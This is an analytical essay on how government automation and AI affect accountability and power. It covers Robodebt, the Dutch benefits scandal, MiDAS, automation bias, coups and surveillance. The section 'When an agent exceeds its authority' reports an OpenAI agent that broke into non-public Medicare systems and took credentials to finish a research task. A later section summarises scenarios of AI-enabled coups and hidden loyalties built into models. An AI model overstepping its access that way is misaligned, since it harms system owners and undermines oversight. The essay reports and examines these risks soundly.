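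Formal arms control is also in poor shape. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), AI may still be one of the more promising subjects for a nuclear agreement, because concern about it has already produced modest cooperation. Rivals can agree on this without much trust, since each is safer if the other's computers can't start a war by mistake.

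## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong?

Most decisions governments automate concern money. A false debt or a cancelled benefit harms one household at a time and rarely makes the news, so an agency can repeat the same mistake for years. This happened in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, and in each case it was hard to say afterwards who was responsible.

### How one mistake becomes thousands

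Suppose 500 caseworkers apply a new benefit rule to 400,000 claims, and each caseworker has a 2% chance of misunderstanding it. About ten will misunderstand it and decide about 8,000 claims wrongly. Now suppose one programmer, with the same 2% chance of misunderstanding the rule, writes it into software that handles every claim. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 8,000, but there is a 98% chance that the misunderstanding affects no claims and a 2% chance that it affects all 400,000.

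Colleagues may notice when ten caseworkers handle claims differently from everyone else. If software treats every claim the same way, nobody has anything to compare it with. On the other hand, a programmer can correct the mistake for everyone at once, so the harm depends heavily on how long the agency takes to find it:

people wrongly affected = decisions per week × share that are wrong × weeks until correction

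An agency that makes 20 times as many decisions a week has to find its mistakes 20 times sooner to keep the harm the same.

Agencies usually learn about mistakes from complaints, which can make errors look rarer than they are. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 bills, all of them wrong, and 300 people appeal and win. If the agency cancels those 300 bills without checking the rest, it may conclude that 3% of its bills were wrong, while the other 9,700 people go on paying.

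Responsibility for an automated decision is also spread across many people. A minister asks for savings, policy officials write a rule, lawyers advise on it, a contractor turns it into code and clerks send the letters. Each of them can say that somebody else made the decision. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Niu argues in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) that AI turns it into a problem of "many layers", because the official who signs a decision can only cite the system's recommendation.

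Sometimes the last person to handle a decision gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Niu's example is an American lawyer who filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The court punished the lawyer in 2023, and nothing happened to the system. That seems fair, since the lawyer had one brief and time to check it, but punishing a clerk who has to approve hundreds of cases a day seems less fair.

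### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government looked for benefit overpayments dating back to 2010–11. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The government therefore used "income averaging", which divides a year's income equally among its 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The student earns nothing in those fortnights and is entitled to the full benefit. Averaging spreads the earnings over the whole year, as if the student had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the software wrongly calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total.

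Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but people who claim benefits often have irregular work. Officials used to check about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves, partly by asking employers. Under Robodebt, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. One Melbourne mother told Michael West Media that she lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to a number of suicides.

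The government had plenty of warning. Its lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, and public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members struck down averaging in numerous cases. The department generally accepted these rulings without appealing, so they stayed unpublished and it kept using averaging on everyone else. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled against the scheme five times, testified to losing the post afterwards (The New Daily, 2024).

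The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Holding individuals responsible took even longer. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In July 2023, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which first declined to investigate because it thought it would add nothing of value (Robertson, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, 2025).

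The National Anti-Corruption Commission later changed course, and announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the government's ombudsman in 2017, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and referred no one for prosecution. A separate inquiry had found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials breached the public service's code of conduct.

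### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the main fault was a harsh rule. Parents can receive a childcare allowance, but they have to pay part of the fees themselves. The tax authority held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing, so a family that received €12,000 and was €200 short on its own contribution could have to repay all of it.

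From 2013 the authority scored applications for risk with a statistical model trained on past cases, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, which made it harder for them to review it fairly. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency.

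The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families in August 2017. The country's highest administrative court had repeatedly accepted the all-or-nothing rule and didn't reverse itself until October 2019, so parents who went to court usually lost. In a 2021 assessment that Niu cites, the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts, blamed rigid enforcement, weak procedural safeguards and a lack of effective remedies.

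The government as a whole accepted responsibility, with few consequences for most of the people who had run it. The state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, most of whom are entitled to at least €30,000 each. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority because Dutch law gives the state immunity for such acts.

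### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and laid off about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's income evenly over a period, so the person appeared to have worked in weeks when they hadn't.

When the records didn't match, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Fraud requires intent, but the only evidence of intent was the mismatch and the missing answer.

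The agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015 after lawsuits and federal pressure. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that the state's own review found errors in 85% of the 40,195 fraud cases the system had decided by itself. Some people went bankrupt or lost their homes before the agency corrected its records. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that victims could sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

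### Would more capable AI make the same mistakes?

All of these systems were much simpler than modern AI. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, MiDAS mostly matched records by fixed rules, and the Dutch model used ordinary statistics. Many agencies still automate mostly with fixed rules. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, uses automation in 600 processes, and iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* reports that about 95% of its automated workflows are rules-based.

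More capable AI could avoid some of the errors but would leave others in place:

| Fault | Where it occurred | Would more capable AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that people earn the same amount all year | Australia, Michigan | Probably, if it could obtain payslips or bank records |
| Treating silence as an admission | Australia, Michigan | Partly, by trying other ways to reach people |
| Demanding everything back for a small shortfall | Netherlands | No, it would apply the rule to more families |
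| Using nationality as a sign of risk | Netherlands | Not reliably, since names and addresses can stand in for it |
| Continuing after lawyers and tribunals object | Australia | No |

A language model would help most with gathering facts. It could extract from a claimant's explanation that the job ended in December and send the employer a request to confirm it. That would probably have prevented most of the false debts in Australia. But officials there could already have asked employers, and the savings depended on not asking. A government that wants the savings may not pay for the better system or may ignore its results.

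A more accurate model also doesn't help if it predicts the wrong thing. Niu cites a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower priority than white patients who were less sick. A better prediction of cost would have reproduced this fault more precisely.

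More capable AI may make some mistakes harder to challenge. A Robodebt victim with the right payslips could redo the calculation and find the error. A model that weighs hundreds of facts can produce a fluent letter explaining its decision, but the reasons in the letter aren't necessarily the ones that produced it. The claimant may spend months refuting reasons that didn't affect the outcome.

Information Age reports that Services Australia has already tested AI for similar work, using models to predict fraudulent claims and rank which debts to recover first. The agency said it hadn't put the debt model into regular use and was still testing the fraud model. Welfare advocates asked it to publish audits of the models' accuracy and bias.

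### Do officials catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments often answer such worries by promising that a person will check the system's output. That check is less reliable if officials have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction and other evidence against it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Neither ordinary citizens nor a group of 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert.

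This is good evidence that officials don't trust algorithms more than human experts. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because someone who trusts a bad algorithm and a bad expert equally will pass on the mistakes of both. In one of the experiments with citizens, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare scandal, which was in the news shortly beforehand, had made them more careful.

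In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked volunteers to judge defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. The volunteers judged less accurately when they saw wrong advice before making up their own minds than when they saw it afterwards. Agencies could therefore ask officials to record a judgement before seeing the system's advice, at least in a sample of cases, although this would lose much of the time the system was meant to save.

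*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre, describes an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The participants weren't government officials, but reviewing a stranger's application is much the same task.

In Michigan's review of actual fraud findings, 44% were wrong when a person had some part in them, compared with 85% when MiDAS acted alone. People may have received different kinds of cases, so we can't credit them with the whole difference. Even if we could, a review process that leaves nearly half of its fraud findings wrong is a weak safeguard.

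Reviewers also introduce mistakes of their own. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose reviewers correct 40% of a system's errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, they reduce the error rate to about 4%. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, they raise the error rate to about 1.6%. As systems improve, reviewing every case may make decisions less accurate unless reviewers improve as well. They probably won't, because it is hard to stay alert for an error that turns up once in a hundred cases.

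An agency might still want an official to decide, so that somebody can hear an objection and has the power to act on it. But the official needs enough time to read the file and permission to disagree with the automated result, and without these can only sign off on it.

### The Chancellor Trap

Niu's February 2026 paper argues that automation can also hide failures from the people in charge. It draws on imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on others to handle their documents. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the regular bureaucracy allowed, so they sent the orders through palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers, but over time they came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and they ended up more powerful than the chancellor.

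In the later Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, which the emperor could approve in red ink. Niu compares this to AI that ranks documents, summarises evidence and drafts decisions. A minister can sign a polished draft in a minute, while reconstructing the case from the original files could take an afternoon, so most will sign without knowing what the system left out.

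Niu expects smooth, private complaint handling to make government failures less visible without necessarily making government safer. Fewer failures would reach the press or the legislature, even if agencies failed as often as before. Overseers who wait for complaints would then hear about problems later, or never.

Niu tested part of this idea with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable was the country's score the previous year on a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. Niu compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general trend.

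A 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. A second method also found a decrease, with the odds of a recorded incident about 47% lower, but it could use only six countries because the other four had incidents every year or never. A separate test found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per million people.

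Niu calls this a "plausibility probe", meaning a check on whether an idea deserves a better test. The data can't show more than that because they include only failures that became public, so a country that hides its failures looks the same as one that prevents them. Niu accepts that the results can't rule out that capable governments really are safer.

Another reason for caution is that the database includes failures of private companies' AI, such as self-driving car crashes, which a better tax website shouldn't keep out of the news. The United Nations also publishes its index only every two years, so some of the annual values can't be new measurements. In a stronger test, outsiders would check a random sample of decisions in many agencies and compare the errors they found with those that had become public.

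Robodebt, one of Niu's main examples, fits the theory only partly. Niu argues that the system insulated the cabinet from the harm it was doing. But critics were loud within 18 months, and the government carried on for almost three more years. Officials also hid the problem by misleading the ombudsman, which they could have done without automation. The Dutch scandal fits better, because each family fought its own case and the courts kept siding with the authority.

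### When software enforces every rule

Automation can also cause harm without making a factual error, when it always applies a rule that only worked because people sometimes didn't apply it. Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops is a small example. The software let cars roll through junctions at up to 5.6 miles an hour, but only on slow roads and when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. After the US road safety regulator objected, the company recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update.

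The update made 53,822 cars stop completely at every stop sign, which no police force could make that many human drivers do. The regulator had a reasonable case for the change, because software can fail to detect a child and a company shouldn't choose which traffic laws its cars obey. But the change applied to every junction at once, and nobody had to consider whether a full stop made any particular junction safer.

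If governments used cameras to enforce the same rule against people, they would in effect change the punishment:

expected fine = chance of being caught × fine

Suppose the fine for a rolling stop is $150 and police catch one in a hundred, so the expected fine is $1.50. If cameras catch all of them, the expected fine rises to $150, a hundredfold increase that no legislature voted for. Cameras would also make mistakes. If they misjudged one stop in a thousand, a careful driver who passes ten stop signs a day would get three or four wrongful fines a year.

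A good argument for perfect enforcement is that it ends the favouritism that discretion allows. Police can no longer overlook a rolling stop for some drivers and use it as an excuse to search others. If legislators had to pay fines like everyone else, they might quickly change a bad law. They could also lower the fine to match the higher chance of being caught.

This argument works best for rules that affect everybody. The Dutch tax authority enforced the childcare rule with hardly any exceptions, but the affected families had little political influence, and it took them years to get the rule changed. Perfect enforcement is therefore most dangerous when a rule will never affect the people who write it.

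### When an agent exceeds its authority

The software in these cases did roughly what its owners set it up to do. AI agents can also take actions nobody asked for, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia in June 2026.

OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, expecting it to use published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model struggled to find the information and took actions "that we had not authorised". The model got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, ran commands, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

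The direct harm was small, but it took the people responsible three months to find out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
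| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | After 10 September | 9 days |

The agent finished its work in about an hour, before dawn. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff then took several days to confirm that the weakness was real.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed for an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical repair.

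In the first email, OpenAI also told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. By 28 September, it was saying that the model had retrieved some. The company may have learned more in between, but the government had to rely on the agent's owner to tell it what the agent had done.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and accepts that the access was unauthorised. Legal responsibility is less clear. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that offences such as unauthorised access to data don't fit AI agents well. An agent isn't a legal person and can't have intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the necessary intention or knowledge. That is very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

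A clerk who broke into another department's computer to finish a report would have to answer for it, and a manager who had encouraged it might too. When an AI agent does the same, there is no clerk to hold responsible, and the manager can truthfully say that the instructions were harmless. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, thinks this lets developers off too lightly, because they build these models to overcome obstacles. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, argues that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

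A government agent that coordinates several departments can't do its job while disconnected, although disconnection is a reasonable demand for a test. It will probably have passwords for the tax, health and benefit records its work requires. It won't need to break in to open a file unrelated to its task, and the department's security team will see an authorised user opening a file.

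## Does automation put more power in fewer hands?

Suppose a minister wants to know which of the government's critics owe back taxes. A clerk at the tax office may ask why, insist on a written order or call a journalist. An AI agent that has the password would run the search, unless somebody had built it to refuse. The minister has the same legal powers in both cases, but needs fewer people's help to use them with the agent. Bullock and colleagues worry that AI could push societies towards a despotic Leviathan in this way, although a state too weak to keep order is dangerous too.

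### Officials who can say no

Officials have some room to delay, leak or refuse abusive orders because politicians can't see everything they think or do. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes this as an overlooked defence of democracy. But states now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can merge records that used to sit in separate systems. A leader could use the merged records to find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

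Suppose 40 people opened a document before it reached a newspaper. An investigator might need weeks to compare their phone records, printing and movements around the building. Software could narrow the list to two or three people in an afternoon, and their colleagues would notice what happened to them. The same records would expose an official who sells people's tax details, so a government also has honest reasons to keep the records. Nagawa argues that the laws protecting officials' independence need updating to deal with such searches.

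A leader might also replace the officials with AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may stop cooperating, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to a single person. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the president goes ahead.

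Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will want it to follow the law. But leaders will push for loyalty to themselves, and it is hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a developer could hide a loyalty inside a system, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Their scenarios involve AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. AI has improved a lot since they wrote, but the scenarios also require governments to give AI jobs that people still do.

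One example of officials refusing an order is the "Saturday Night Massacre". On 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead. His deputy also refused and lost his job, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. The refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they made it a much bigger scandal, and within two weeks there was a new prosecutor.

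Many officials obey unlawful orders, so relying on officials to block them will often fail. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion had orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a far smaller wrong, but officials kept it going for years after government lawyers had doubted that it was legal.

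Leaks are a more robust check, because they work even if nearly everyone obeys. If n people know about an order, and each independently has a chance l of revealing it, then

chance that somebody reveals it = 1 − (1 − l)ⁿ

Suppose each person has only a 0.5% chance of talking. With 1,000 people involved, the order will almost certainly come out. Automation reduces n, and monitoring the remaining staff reduces l:

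| People who know | Each has a 0.5% chance of talking | Monitoring cuts the chance to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |

Real officials influence one another, so these aren't forecasts. But they show why the two changes are much more dangerous together, and why the poor record of human refusal isn't a good reason to stop worrying about them.

Resistance by officials also has a downside. A civil servant who stalls a lawful policy out of personal dislike is overruling the voters. This worries some of the people who want leaders to have tighter control over the bureaucracy.

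### Who directs American agencies?

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court gave presidents more control over some expert agencies. Its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of those agencies from dismissal by the president. A rule in February and an executive order in June had also moved some career officials into jobs from which the government can dismiss them at will.

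Caputo interprets *Slaughter* as an attempt to make responsibility clearer, because voters know whom to blame if the president directs every agency. The Court also moved some power away from the executive in 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law and sent some civil-penalty cases from agencies' own judges to ordinary courts with juries. Caputo agrees with the Court that accountability has eroded, but thinks its remedy will leave the government less capable.

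Those other rulings help people challenge an agency's decisions. *Slaughter* affects who gives the orders inside the agency, which matters more when software carries them out. Suppose an agency uses a system to decide which companies to investigate, and the White House wants it to focus more on companies that fund the opposition. A protected commissioner could have refused and stayed in the job. Now the president can replace that commissioner with somebody more willing. The new commissioner would once have had to persuade or replace hundreds of investigators, some of whom might have talked to the press. With an automated system, a change to the instructions could affect every case the same day.

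Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) argues that the Department of Government Efficiency's vision for AI had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public, but that another administration could use the same technology well. It could, but it would also inherit any system built to control the agencies. Leaders who expect to lose an election one day therefore have a selfish reason not to build one. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point, and compare such restraint to George Washington's decision not to seek a third term.

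### When a state needs its people less

Rulers have often conceded rights to people whose taxes and military service they needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this influence without anyone planning a coup. People now steer governments and economies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because neither can function without their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, governments and companies lose a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Deliberate influence also weakens, since a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

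A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits rather than its citizens' labour would have little incentive to give those citizens representation. Political scientists have long discussed this problem in "rentier states", which get most of their money from oil or another natural resource. Their rulers don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and they can use the money to buy support or pay for police.

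The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that relying more on oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. The comparison suggests that AI revenue would be most dangerous where institutions are weak when the money arrives. But a state with enough capable AI might not need people to staff its army and ministries, as even an oil state does.

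Retired people are a good counterexample to the idea that governments heed only those they need. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, but politicians still compete hard for their votes. However, pensioners vote in a system that other people can defend. If a government cancelled an election today, workers could shut down the ports and power stations. It is much less clear what would protect the election if machines ran both.

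Kulveit and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off, and they reply that earlier technology still needed people to use it. The second is that the public will notice the change and stop it. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money influencing policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to organise against them.

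Kulveit and colleagues also concede that governments run by people have committed genocide. Those governments still depended on people, who kept some influence and could eventually bring down a system that didn't meet their basic needs. This protection was fairly weak and came too late for the victims, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove even that. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

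Rich countries are still a long way from this. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes raised about 84% of US federal revenue, while taxes on company profits raised about 11%. If that gap began to close quickly, the argument would become much more urgent. People might keep comfortable incomes, from benefits or shares in AI companies, while having less and less say in how the economy or the government works.

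### Does surveillance suppress protest?

The evidence is better on whether AI already helps rulers suppress dissent. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of world news, to records of what local police and security agencies had bought from facial-recognition companies.

After unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), local agencies' purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that agencies were mainly reacting to it.

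It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because places may buy more facial recognition in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest on a particular day but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They identified the weather that usually goes with unrest, then checked whether it led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

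A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, though cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't have the same effect, so better local government in general probably doesn't fully explain the result.

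This is unusually good evidence for such a secretive subject, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range for the main effect from almost nothing to about half. News reports may also miss some unrest because China controls its press, although the results were similar for more and less politically sensitive events. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

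They also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance technology to stay in power may therefore help improve the technology available to it and to other governments.

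A year after buying the technology, police departments also hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues predict. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes Chinese police robots that patrol public places, recognise wanted people and follow them until officers arrive. The state still needs an officer to make the arrest, but it needs fewer to patrol the streets. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to attack a crowd because their neighbours are in it, a reason to refuse that robots don't have.

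Unrest can fall while harm continues. If a factory keeps leaking solvent into a river, the people protesting outside the town hall may be parents of sick children. If police keep them at home, the protests stop, but the river remains poisonous and officials in the capital may not hear about it.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that using AI to identify opponents can eventually hurt the rulers. When a system wrongly flags loyal people, they learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. When it misses real opponents, the regime may feel secure while opposition grows out of sight. This is compatible with the Chinese results, because a government could face fewer public protests for years, while its citizens live under surveillance, and then face a larger one.

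### Can a supplier say no?

As software takes over officials' work, its suppliers become some of the few organisations that can still refuse a government. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has spent most of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic over whether suppliers should be able to refuse.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department told the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

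Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally applied the label in March. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a software company. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work throughout.

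Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. It objected to autonomous warfare because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and argued that "lawful" is therefore too weak a limit. No agency had enough staff to read through millions of people's records, so legislators may never have banned it.

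The courts have disagreed, partly because the government relied on two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. The restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The department had given the company a top-secret clearance while the restrictions were in force. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

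A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the government didn't have to show a bad motive. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off, but it shaped the model's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the department couldn't keep using an old version indefinitely.

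Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's systems, and the California ruling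 has set aside the other label.

The majority's point about new versions applies to every AI supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the department replaces Anthropic with a company that accepts all lawful uses, it removes the contractual restrictions but still depends on a model that someone else trained.

A company's terms are also weak protection for the public. The government needs only one capable supplier to agree. If there were five, and each had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. The threat of a damaging label makes refusal even less likely. Citizens can't vote on a company's terms either, and its next chief executive could drop them. It would be much better for Congress to decide whether the army may use AI to watch Americans, because its decision would bind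 every supplier and every secretary.

### Depending on a supplier

The 180-day deadline gives a rough idea of how hard it can be for a government to leave a supplier. If a company raises its prices or demands a favourable law, a ministry that can switch suppliers in a week can refuse, but one that needs six months may have to give in, especially if the system pays pensions or directs ambulances. The United Arab Emirates has 17 partners for its government platform, but this won't help much if each critical service works with only one of them.

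Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. They also want to stop any one person from directing enough military systems to stage a coup. Using several providers would limit the damage if one of them had built a hidden loyalty into its models, but it would also make it easier for a government to bypass a supplier that refused to help with something terrible. That trade-off is probably worth accepting, since a company's willingness to refuse is an unreliable safeguard, but it means that limits on the government have to come from elsewhere.

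A government could also come to depend on AI companies for money. If a handful of them provided most of its revenue, it would have to take their wishes seriously. Citizens would then have lost power without the government gaining much of it.

### Citizens, courts and rivals have AI too

Rulers aren't the only ones who can gain from new technology. People who would once have given up can now write an appeal, as in Germany's social courts. Judges and legislators could use AI to check agencies' records, as Caputo suggests, and so could opposition parties, local governments and journalists. Beraja and colleagues themselves cite research showing that social media has helped protest movements in many countries.

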